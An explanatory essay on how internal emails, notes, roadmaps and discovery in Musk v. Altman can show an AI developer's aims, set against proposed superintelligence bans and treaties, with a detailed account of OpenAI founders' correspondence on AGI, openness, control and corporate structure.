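# Internal roadmaps, emails and litigation discovery as evidence of AI developers' aims

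## Why an AI developer's aim may need proving

An AI developer's internal records are the emails, chat messages, private notes and plans that its people write for one another or for themselves and do not intend the public to see. Lawsuits have made some of these records public in recent years, most fully *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The records also matter for regulation. Some researchers and politicians want to prohibit superintelligence, loosely AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Such a prohibition has to take effect before anyone finishes building superintelligence, so somebody must decide which current projects count as attempts to build it.

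Hardware alone does not show what an AI developer is aiming for. A company that wants a better coding assistant and a company that wants a system able to design its own successors can rent the same chips and use much the same methods for a training run, the long computation that sets a model's internal parameters. For months they may have much the same model. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty under which inspectors would first work out whether chips are training a new model or running an old one. The treaty would also cap training runs at 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), a measure of total computation. But they acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and by their estimates two ordinary models already exceed the cap (DeepSeek-R1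 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24). The size of a run is therefore weak evidence of what the developer wants from it.

Developers' public goals are some evidence of their aims. Scher and colleagues note that many laboratories openly aim to build AI that surpasses people at all cognitive tasks. But companies announce goals partly to attract money and staff, and under a ban they would have a strong reason to stop announcing them. What their employees wrote privately, before the companies had that reason, could then be some of the best evidence left.

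### Whether a ban would turn on purpose

The best-known call for prohibition is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. The signatories ask for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and until the public firmly supports it. They range from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, to the political strategist Steve Bannon (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Tens of thousands of people had signed by the end of 2025, according to Scher and colleagues.

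The statement is only thirty words long, and its central phrase could be written into law in several ways. "Development of superintelligence" could mean work that produces superintelligence, work that is likely to produce it, or work done in order to produce it. Only the third definition would require the enforcer to prove the developer's purpose. The institute's accompanying note contrasts superintelligence with useful AI "tools", but this does not settle which definition applies, because customers can use a model as a tool while its makers treat it as a step towards superintelligence.

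Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would ban AI systems based on their capabilities. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the bill's two definitions: a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill also separately bans systems with "precursor" traits, which include the ability to deceive people, modify the system's own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*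 (2026). Neither the definitions nor the precursor ban depends on what the developer wanted.

The bill's criminal penalties make a developer's state of mind relevant. They cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the bill. Recklessness in criminal law usually means consciously disregarding a substantial risk, so a prosecutor would want to know what the developer's staff believed about their system, and an email in which they discussed the risk would bear directly on the charge. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary released before the bill's text, sponsors Sanders and Casar also promise penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the prohibitions, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals. American criminal law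 ordinarily requires intent for an attempt. If that rule applies here, purpose would matter most where a project has failed or is unfinished and there is no superintelligent system to test.

The most detailed draft treaty, set out in *An International Agreement* (2025), largely removes the need to prove a developer's aim. Scher and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Article I of the full text says no party may develop superintelligence or "seek to develop" it, and the second ban depends on the party's purpose. But under Article II, AI development that lacks authorisation and breaks the treaty's training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An inspector who finds an illegal training run of 10^25 FLOP therefore does not have to establish its purpose.

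That assumption does not cover a laboratory that stays under the training limits while looking for a more efficient route to superintelligence. Such a laboratory would still be seeking to develop superintelligence, and Article I applies to development "by any means", so the treaty's enforcers would have to show the aim in some other way. This gap matters because better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same amount of computation, which is why the draft also restricts research. A few researchers testing a new training method are also much harder to detect from activity in a data centre than a frontier training run is.

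Other proposals regulate inputs, so no one has to prove a developer's aim. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) opens with a complaint that a few companies "are trying to create" systems that outperform human reasoning, but it proposes a limit on computation. Senator Josh Hawley's evaluation bill, summarised in LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, likewise identifies the systems it covers by how developers trained them. It would fine companies that evade federal testing at least $1 million a day.

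Whether lawmakers should include a purpose element at all is debatable. One argument for including it is that a capability test can cover a very wide range of systems. The first precursor trait in the Sanders–Casar bill is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors have said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. On that description, the article in Reason argues, the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies already have. A purpose requirement would spare a developer who wanted only a good programming tool. The protocol on blinding laser weapons is a partial precedent from arms control, since it prohibits the use of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness but not the use of other military lasers.

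Scher and colleagues quote that protocol and find it too weak for their case, since it doesn't stop a state from making such a weapon by accident. They believe a single superintelligent system could lead to human extinction, and if so, a rule that excuses everyone who did not mean to build one fails to address the main danger. A purpose rule also gives developers a reason to write nothing down about their aims. How much weight these objections deserve depends largely on how likely one thinks an accidental superintelligence is. Purpose is a sensible dividing line for someone who expects superintelligence to come only from a deliberate, well-funded programme, but anyone who thinks ordinary product work could produce it by accident will see purpose as, at best, a reason to punish some violators more than others.

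### Purpose, motive, knowledge and prediction

Arguments about what a company "intended" tend to confuse four ideas. *Purpose* is the result a person or organisation acts to bring about. *Motive* is the reason for wanting that result, such as money, rivalry or safety. *Knowledge* is awareness that a result will follow, or that some fact is true, whether or not the person wants it. A *prediction* is a judgement that something is likely, and it may be wrong.

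Suppose an engineer on a team that builds coding models writes to a colleague, "this will probably end in superintelligence." This is a prediction, and the engineer could make it while working hard to bring superintelligence about, while dreading it and staying for the salary, or while thinking the whole industry is drifting towards it whatever one team does. If the engineer also has test results in which the model designs better versions of itself without help, the engineer knows something that would matter a great deal to anyone investigating recklessness, but this still doesn't establish purpose. Evidence of purpose would be signs that the engineer chose between options because one of them led to superintelligence, for example by picking the training method that improved self-improvement over the one that customers preferred, or by asking for more chips when progress towards superintelligence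 stalled. Criminal lawyers sometimes test for purpose by asking about failure, which here means asking whether the engineer would think the work had failed if the product shipped and sold well but superintelligence never came.

Motive is the easiest of the four to confuse with purpose, because people offer a good motive as a defence to a charge about purpose. Scher and colleagues report that Musk has indicated he joined the race to superintelligence because he believed it would happen without him. That belief explains why he wants to take part, but it would not be a defence under a rule against trying to build superintelligence. Nor would a wish to make the technology safe, though either motive might affect the sentence.

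A developer's recorded fears are similarly ambiguous. Altman once called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Readers who already suspect OpenAI of recklessness will take this as an admission, while those who trust the company will take it as proof of caution. The statement alone shows what Altman believed about the danger, but not what he was trying to do.

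### What different records could show

What an internal record can prove depends partly on who was meant to read it. Three kinds often appear in litigation: statements to colleagues, notes to oneself, and adopted plans.

A statement to a colleague, usually an email or a chat message, is good evidence of what the recipient learned and when. It is less reliable evidence of what the sender wanted, since people write to colleagues to persuade, reassure or impress them. It can also be evidence about someone other than the developer. In March 2018, after Altman had told Microsoft of plans for a commercial venture, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to colleagues, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" The message shows that a senior Microsoft executive saw a possible conflict with the donors' expectations, but it is only one outsider's inference about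 OpenAI's own purpose.

Lawyers prize private notes as evidence of what their writers sincerely believed and wanted, because the writers had no reader to persuade. But people also use private notes to try out ideas, vent and rehearse arguments they later reject, and they rarely record which of these they are doing. The personal files of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, became the most contested evidence of this kind in *Musk v. Altman*.

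An adopted plan is one that people with authority have approved and begun to carry out. A roadmap, an internal plan that sets goals, dates and usually resources, counts as an adopted plan once the company acts on it. Such a plan comes closest to showing the purpose of an *organisation*, rather than of one employee, because it ties a stated goal to money and staff. In August 2018 Altman sent Musk a draft term sheet for a for-profit company, OpenAI LP. At that point it was only a proposal. In March 2019 OpenAI announced the company, and afterwards moved into it all the nonprofit's employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property. Those transfers made it clear that OpenAI was carrying out the proposal deliberately. It is harder to infer the members' reasons from such documents, because a plan usually gives the official justification and people may agree to it for quite different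 motives.

### How discovery brings records out

Companies do not normally volunteer any of this. In the United States the usual way to get it is discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records and answer questions under oath. (Government agencies can also demand records without first suing.)

The claims in the complaint determine what is relevant in discovery. Under the federal rules, a party may ask for any unprivileged material that bears on a claim or defence, so long as the burden is proportionate to the needs of the case. Each side sends the other written requests for categories of document, such as all messages between two executives about corporate structure in a given period. The recipient normally has 30 days to answer or object. In practice, the lawyers negotiate for weeks or months over whose accounts to search and which search terms to use,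 and take unresolved disputes to the judge. People and companies outside the case may receive a subpoena, a legal order to produce records or testify.

Lawyers for the producing side read the documents the search finds, withhold any that are irrelevant or privileged (mainly requests for legal advice and the advice itself), and hand over the rest. The public does not see the documents at this stage. The parties have generally agreed to a protective order, which lets them mark documents confidential and limits who may read them.

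Depositions follow document production or overlap with it. A witness answers the opposing lawyers' questions under oath, ordinarily for no more than seven hours, and a reporter transcribes the testimony. Lawyers use depositions to confirm that a document is genuine and to get its writer to commit to an explanation. Brockman had to answer questions about his notes under oath. A company may also have to name someone to testify on its behalf, and OpenAI's designated witness described the transfer of staff and intellectual property to the for-profit company.

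Records reach the public mainly when a party files them in court. A lawyer asking for a ruling attaches supporting documents as exhibits. American court files are open by default. A party that wants an exhibit kept secret must ask the judge to seal it, and in California's federal courts it must give compelling reasons if the exhibit concerns the merits of the case. Often the judge allows some lines to be blacked out and releases the rest. At trial, the judge also decides which exhibits the jury may see under the rules of evidence.

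The opposing sides in a lawsuit select what enters the published record. Each side searches a large body of documents for the lines that help it most, and only a small part of the documents they exchange become exhibits. A damning sentence may be typical of its author or the worst thing the author wrote in ten years, and an outsider with only the exhibits often cannot tell which.

### The dispute between Musk and OpenAI

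Musk, Altman, Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Musk gave it about $38 million. He first sued in a California state court, then in August 2024 sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in federal court in northern California. He later pursued claims against Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. He said he had given the money on two conditions, that OpenAI make its technology open source and that it remain a nonprofit. By his account, Altman and Brockman reassured him about the second condition in late 2017 and early 2018 while secretly planning a for-profit company.

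The founders' goals mattered because, under California law, making a promise implies an intention to keep it, so a promise made without that intention can be fraud. A founder who sincerely meant to keep OpenAI a nonprofit and changed his mind a year later would not have committed fraud, but one who had already decided otherwise when he made the promise might have. Musk also had to show that the speaker knew the assurance was false and meant him to rely on it, and that he reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result. His separate claim for breach of charitable trust raised the question of whether he himself had intended the money for a specific charitable use or simply for OpenAI's general work.

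OpenAI's lawyers answered that the assurances were not statements of fact and that Musk had given most of the money before they were made. They also argued that he could not have relied on them, since by his own testimony he had begun to suspect in 2017 that he was "being swindled", and pointed out that he had himself suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla. On these grounds they asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that a judge may give only if no material fact is genuinely in dispute. After a hearing on 7 January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused and sent the claims against OpenAI to a jury, which found in May that Musk had sued too late. Her order quotes many of the internal records at length. But a judge deciding such a motion must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the side opposing it, so when she wrote that Brockman's notes "could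 be read to suggest" an intent to deceive, she was describing a reading open to a jury without adopting it herself.

The purpose in dispute in the case was turning a nonprofit into a business. Nobody disputed that the founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and the judge kept arguments about human extinction out of the trial. The lawyers had little reason to press the questions of what the founders meant by AGI and how far their private messages go beyond their public mission.

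## What OpenAI's founders told one another about their goals

Between 2015 and 2018 OpenAI's founders wrote to one another about what they wanted to build, who should control it and who would pay. They did so years before anyone sued, while also describing their goals to journalists, recruits and donors, so a reader can compare the private account with the public one. The private account adds relatively little about the goal that matters most to a ban on superintelligence, because by about 2017 OpenAI was openly saying that it meant to build AGI. The two accounts differ more on openness, control and corporate structure.

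Lawyers filed some of the messages as exhibits in Musk's lawsuit, and OpenAI published others on its website in March and December 2024. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* presents both sets in date order, with every email checked against the originals. The main correspondents are Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator; Musk; Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe; and Sutskever, who left Google to become OpenAI's research director. Shivon Zilis, who advised OpenAI and worked for Musk, often carried messages between them.

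### Building AGI

Altman opened the discussion in an email to Musk on 25 May 2015. He wrote that he had wondered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If somebody was going to build it, he preferred "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. Musk replied two hours later that this was "Probably worth a conversation", and Altman soon followed up with a plan. Musk has since given much the same reason as Altman for joining the race to superintelligence.

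Altman sent the plan to Musk on 24 June. The new laboratory would try to "create the first general AI" and use it to give individuals more power, with safety as "a first-class requirement". He proposed to start with seven to ten researchers. A governing group of five, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use the technology when it was not obvious what would be good for the world. Altman also planned to write a public letter on AI regulation but wanted to hold it back until the project was under way. Musk replied that evening, "Agree on all".

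OpenAI was less direct when it introduced itself to the public on 11 December 2015. It gave its goal as advancing "digital intelligence" to benefit humanity as a whole (OpenAI, 2015). It wrote that it was hard to predict when human-level AI would come within reach, but that when it did, the world would need a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. OpenAI hoped to become that institution. A careful reader could infer that it intended to build human-level AI, but OpenAI did not say so plainly, and it did not mention wanting to be first.

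Its legal papers were vaguer still. In the summary judgment order in *Musk v. Altman*, the judge quotes a founding purpose of funding "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence", which does not mention AGI. (The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a running list of trial exhibits, attributes to the same 2015 filing a purpose clause that does name AGI, but that wording probably comes from a later version.)

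OpenAI later became more open about its aim of building AGI. It wrote that its mission "is to build safe AGI" on an undated mission page, probably from 2017 given its staff count of 60. On 2 April 2018 Altman sent Musk a draft of the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles due for release the following week. In it, OpenAI undertook to "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI". The draft defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable creative work. Musk replied, "Sounds fine". The founders had gone further in private than in public about this goal in 2015, but by 2018 their private statements largely repeated their public ones, and OpenAI's website was enough to show that it was trying to build AGI.

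The emails add detail about how OpenAI expected to build AGI and how soon. On 12 July 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman under the subject line "The business of building AGI". He thought that in as little as four years a single overnight experiment might use so much computation that, given the right algorithm, there was "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". Finding the algorithm, he thought, would take another two to four years. He wrote that to stay in the business OpenAI needed to have the best results in the field every year, increase its graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train AI models) from 600 to 5,000, and grow its staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020.

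This email was a roadmap, and OpenAI followed it at least in part. Sutskever wanted 120 people by January 2019, and OpenAI had around 100 that March. Some of his forecasts were far too optimistic, such as his expectation that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years. He was asking a funder for money, so he had a reason to shorten the dates but much less reason to misstate the goal.

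Two of Sutskever's messages touch on AI beyond the human level. In a progress report to Musk and Brockman on 12 June 2017, he described self-play, in which AI agents improve by competing against one another, as a key path to AGI. The agents always face opponents of about their own strength, so the way to win is to become "more and more intelligent, without bound". He thought this would be as true of a group of "super intelligences" as of a group of children. In January 2016 he had also written about a "hard takeoff", a sudden and steep rise in an AI's abilities. These messages are evidence that Sutskever believed a method he recommended had no natural stopping point at the human level, but not that going beyond that level was the purpose. Nobody in the published emails sets superintelligence as the goal.

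Altman came closer to separating purpose from commercial success in August 2018, when he wrote to Musk about the planned for-profit company. He wrote that he was not doing the work for the money and did not expect to take any equity, according to PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case*. But he might want a share if it seemed that OpenAI would "build something valuable" instead of AGI. He apparently saw a valuable company without AGI as a different undertaking, which is close to the distinction a lawyer testing for purpose would look for. This evidence is weaker because Altman was explaining a profit-making company to a man who had funded a nonprofit, so he had good reason to sound unselfish.

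### Openness

OpenAI's founders began discussing exceptions to open release before the launch, although the company's name and early publicity suggested that it would give its work away. Altman's June 2015 plan included a continuing conversation about "what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". In October he proposed to Musk a safety board that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, The Verge reports. On 20 November he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Musk seemed keener on free release, and that month he suggested calling the laboratory "Freemind", to convey "digital intelligence that will be freely available to all".

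OpenAI promised less in its launch text than some readers took from it. It said it would "strongly" encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world, but Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, reported the same day that OpenAI would make any advances publicly available. In the copy that Conn (2015) posted on launch day for the Future of Life Institute, in *OpenAI Announced*, AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". On OpenAI's website the phrase now ends at "as possible", so the gap between the private emails and the public text looks wider today than it was in 2015.

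The most quoted exchange on openness began on 2 January 2016, when someone whose name is redacted in the published version emailed Musk. The writer had seen Musk, Altman and others praising open-source AI in interviews, and warned that the approach might increase the danger to the world. Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman. Sutskever replied to all three that if a hard takeoff happens, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term, and possibly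 the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

This contradicts the picture of OpenAI that Higginbotham gave her readers, and it qualifies the launch text. But OpenAI soon disclosed the qualification. On 21 March 2016 Brockman sent Musk his draft answers to a fact-checker at *Wired*, who had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman proposed to say that giving it away was the best approach in the short term, but that later it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. OpenAI would still give away the *benefits* of all its research. Musk approved the answers six hours later. OpenAI also said on its mission page that it expected to create formal processes for keeping some technologies private on safety grounds, and in the draft Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

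The founders were less candid about recruitment. In his answers for *Wired*, Brockman presented free release simply as what would most benefit the world. Sutskever may well have believed that too, but when he wrote to colleagues, the only reason he gave was that it helped with hiring. While drafting the launch announcement with Altman, Musk told him on 8 December 2015, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." The announcement is therefore weaker evidence of the founders' aims than it looks, because they wrote it partly to attract recruits.

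Musk's "Yup" counts against his later claim that he gave money on condition that OpenAI make its technology open source. But a one-word reply does not show that he accepted every step of Sutskever's argument, and OpenAI's founding documents also committed it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit". The email gives little support to the claim that commercial secrecy was the plan from the start. Sutskever's reason for sharing less was danger, and he did not suggest withholding research in order to sell it. OpenAI later promised on its mission page that it would "not keep information private for private benefit".

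### Rivalry and control

On 22 November 2015, discussing how OpenAI should present itself, Brockman told Musk that he hoped to "enter the field as a neutral group" and shift the conversation towards humanity winning rather than any particular company. He thought this was also the best way to become a leading research institution. OpenAI followed this approach in its launch text, promising to "freely collaborate with others" and mentioning no rivals.

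In private, the founders were preoccupied with one rival, DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014 and that Demis Hassabis leads. On OpenAI's launch day, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, and asked whether he could raise everyone's pay. A few hours later Musk wrote to the founding team that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin". On 19 February 2016 he told Sutskever, Brockman and Altman that DeepMind's chance of success within two or three years was probably above 10 percent, though perhaps not above 50. Three days later he wrote to Brockman, "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress", and objected to what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

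The rivalry also affected how OpenAI spent its money. The day after the launch, it raised each founding researcher's salary by $100,000, to $275,000, and asked them to promise to ignore counteroffers. Musk's complaint about mental stress came in a reply to Brockman's questions about pay, in which he favored paying more. This spending is evidence that the founders meant what they said about DeepMind.

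By 2017 the founders were looking for ways to get ahead of everyone else. In his July roadmap Sutskever wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", partly through exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras. On 21 July Musk forwarded Brockman and Sutskever a news story about China's AI ambitions and wrote that China would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed. Brockman replied with a path in three stages: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit with its own hardware from 2018, and then a "Government project", with question marks for the date.

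In public, OpenAI stated a milder version of the same ambition. It wrote on its mission page that being at the forefront would let it "influence the conditions under which AGI is created". In private, Sutskever hoped for a real chance at "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". The wording is nearly identical, but the public version omits the exclusive chips. The private texts contradict the neutral image OpenAI presented in 2015, but they mostly repeat what it was telling the public about leadership by 2017.

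The founders also expressed some restraint in their emails. On 31 January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". Two months later the draft Charter included a promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. Under the heading "Moral high ground", Brockman had described this outlook as something "we need to communicate", so it was partly about reputation from the beginning.

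The founders' public principles and private negotiations conflicted most sharply over who would control AGI. On 27 April 2016 Musk wrote, in reply to a question from *The New York Times*, that AI's power should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", and that this was why the founders had created OpenAI. In the summer of 2017 they began negotiating over a for-profit company, which Musk wanted to run.

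Zilis summarised the other side's worries for Musk on 28 August. Brockman and Sutskever's one fixed demand seemed to be an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk found this "very annoying". On 13 September he told Sutskever that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this control would shrink quickly to about 25 percent of the influence as the board grew. An ownership table from the same month gave Musk 51.2 percent and the other three about 11 percent each. His wealth manager, Jared Birchall, described it as a proposal by Brockman and Sutskever, so they were evidently prepared to give Musk a majority at that point.

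Sutskever and Brockman changed their minds within days. On 20 September Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts", signed by himself and Brockman. They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", while OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create such a dictatorship, and said it was therefore a bad idea to build a company in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose. They asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was "truly" his "primary motivation". They also admitted that they had let the prospect of financial return in two or three years drive their own decisions.

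Musk answered nine minutes later with an ultimatum: "Either go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit." He would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay. Altman replied the next morning, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" (When OpenAI (2024) published the exchange, it put Altman's reply at the same minute as Musk's ultimatum. The email archive and the court both date it to the following day.)

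Evidence from earlier that month suggests that Musk was willing to give up the nonprofit form and returned to it when he could not have the company on his terms, although the ultimatum read alone shows a donor insisting on a nonprofit. He had told Zilis and others that they should get going on "creating the OpenAI B Corp", meaning a for-profit with a stated public mission, and Birchall registered such a company on 15 September, five days before the ultimatum. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Altman told the jury in 2026 that Musk had claimed to want control only in the early days but would not sign a contract to that effect. Altman was a defendant recalling events from nine years earlier, but the emails of the time support his main point, that Musk sought control.

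Altman committed himself to very little in his reply, since a person can be enthusiastic about one structure while exploring another. Brockman's private notes later became important to the question of how sincere he and Altman were in these weeks.

The quarrel may be better evidence of what OpenAI was building than its mission statements. Brockman and Sutskever risked losing one of their largest donors over control of a technology that did not exist. They probably would not have done so unless they thought they had a real chance of creating it and that it would give its owner extraordinary power. Yet they also admitted that, until that week, they had been ready to "sweep the long-term AGI control questions under the rug". The founders kept their public principle of distributed power, but only after coming close to agreeing to give it up.

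### Money and corporate structure

Musk chose OpenAI's first public funding figure partly for appearances. On 22 November 2015 he told Brockman that they needed "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook, and proposed announcing a commitment of $1 billion. "This is real," he added, and said he would cover whatever others did not provide. At its launch, OpenAI announced that its funders had committed $1 billion, of which it expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. OpenAI later said it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, according to Metz and Ghaffary (2024), in *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business*. The email does not prove that the announcement was false, because Musk may have fully intended to honour his guarantee.

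Musk had early doubts about the nonprofit form. On 20 November 2015 he told Altman that it would probably be better to have "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (an ordinary company alongside a charity), though in another email that month he favoured an independent, purely charitable organisation. In December 2016 he told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because he thought OpenAI's people felt less urgency than DeepMind's.

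The founders then all moved towards a for-profit because of estimates of computing costs. In his June 2017 report Sutskever argued that 95 percent of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs within a month or two. The next day Musk asked for the cheapest way to make sure that computing power was "not a constraint". In the July roadmap Sutskever estimated that hardware would cost up to $12 million over the next year, plus $5 million to $6 million in running costs. Spending would have to grow exponentially after that, though he thought OpenAI could ultimately build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware.

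These estimates only partly support OpenAI's account of why it had to change its structure. The estimated cost for the first year was slightly less than the $5 million a quarter that Musk was already giving, although his donations also had to help pay for salaries. The case for a for-profit depended on the later years, and so on Sutskever's forecast that ever more computation would lead to AGI. The founders' willingness to reorganise the institution around that forecast is further evidence of their purpose.

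By mid-July they were discussing the change openly among themselves. On 13 July Brockman told Zilis that Musk had called the nonprofit the right structure early on but perhaps not now. Brockman added that he and Sutskever agreed. On 20 July Sutskever listed "Designing the for-profit structure" among the coming tasks in an update to Musk and Brockman. OpenAI's mission page described it as a nonprofit whose staff were dedicated to the mission "regardless of the opportunities for selfish gain". This was still accurate about its legal form, but donors could not have learned from it what the founders were planning.

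After the talks collapsed in September, the founders looked for other sources of money. In January 2018 they considered an initial coin offering, a public sale of digital tokens, but Musk refused to support it. On 31 January he told Brockman, Sutskever and Altman that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". That night Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, proposed to Musk that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow" and help the company develop self-driving cars, whose revenue would pay for AI research at Google's scale. A few hours later Musk forwarded the proposal to Sutskever and Brockman, adding that Karpathy was "exactly right". The summary judgment order attributes the "cash cow" phrase to Musk, but Karpathy wrote it.

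Brockman's reply to Musk on 31 January reads differently depending on which lines are quoted. The judge quotes his view that OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit" because its "biggest tool is the moral high ground". In the same email, Brockman told Musk that the people they had approached had an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". PC Gamer reports that Zilis told Musk on 11 February that OpenAI's leaders had not decided between donations, selling equity and a private sale of tokens. On 25 March she told him that Altman was considering an investment with returns capped at fifty times the stake. Musk therefore knew a year before OpenAI LP appeared that a for-profit was possible, whatever assurances he had received.

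In March 2019 Altman sent Musk the draft announcement of OpenAI LP, which said that OpenAI had considered becoming a for-profit but was "afraid that doing so would mean giving up our mission". The draft omitted most of what had happened. By OpenAI's own later account, the founders and Musk had agreed in 2017 that a for-profit was the next step, and they fell out over his demand for control. The 2019 wording is defensible, because Brockman and Sutskever did think that Musk's control would betray the mission. But it would have led readers to think that the founders had hesitated over profit, and the emails show that their concern was mainly Musk's control. The private record contradicts the public one more clearly on structure than on any other goal.

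### Kevin Scott's question about the donors

One of the most cited comments on OpenAI's change of direction came from Kevin Scott of Microsoft. On 7 March 2018, two weeks after Musk left OpenAI's board, Scott wrote to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and other colleagues about Altman's plan for a commercial venture. He wondered whether the big donors knew about the plan, and said he could not imagine they had funded "an open effort" to gather machine-learning talent so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back".

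Scott testified about the email in May 2026. According to GeekWire, a technology news site, he told the jury that he had been asking whether OpenAI even had standing to pursue the plans it was pitching, and that the donor he had in mind was his friend Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, not Musk. Later in 2018, he learned over dinner with Altman that Hoffman was investing in the for-profit. If Scott was thinking of Hoffman, he guessed wrong about what that donor would accept.

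His testimony has weak points. Scott worked for a defendant and was explaining a damaging sentence eight years after he wrote it. He said he did not know at the time whether OpenAI released its technology as open source, although he had called OpenAI "an open effort" in the email. Musk's lawyer then showed him an earlier message in which Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, told him that OpenAI was sharing its work openly as a "basic tenet".

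At least one other funder seems to have had the objection Scott imagined. On 22 September 2017 Zilis told Musk that, according to Altman, "Holden was irked by the move to for-profit" and might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. This was presumably Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, which granted OpenAI $30 million that year, as Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* notes. Although the report reached Musk third-hand, it and Hoffman's investment together suggest that OpenAI's donors had different understandings of what they were paying for.

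Scott's colleagues also misjudged OpenAI's aims at times. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the filed documents, reports that early in 2018 Horvitz suspected OpenAI was training AI agents to play the video game *Dota 2* out of a need to show "how AI can crush humans" and so support Musk's warnings about AI. But the founders' own messages show that Sutskever treated such games as a test of self-play and large-scale computing, on the way to AGI. Horvitz seems to have guessed wrong even though he was an expert who had talked to Brockman. An outsider's email about a developer's purpose therefore deserves much less weight than the developer's own planning documents, even when the outsider is well informed.

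### What the published messages leave out

Both sides chose messages that helped them. In December 2024, OpenAI published its selection under the title "Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit", with a timeline arguing that case. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* said the post was meant to show the company's side. GeekWire calls the exhibits filed in January 2026 a partial record selected to support Musk's claims. Where the two selections overlap, as with "Honest Thoughts", readers can be fairly confident that the text is genuine.

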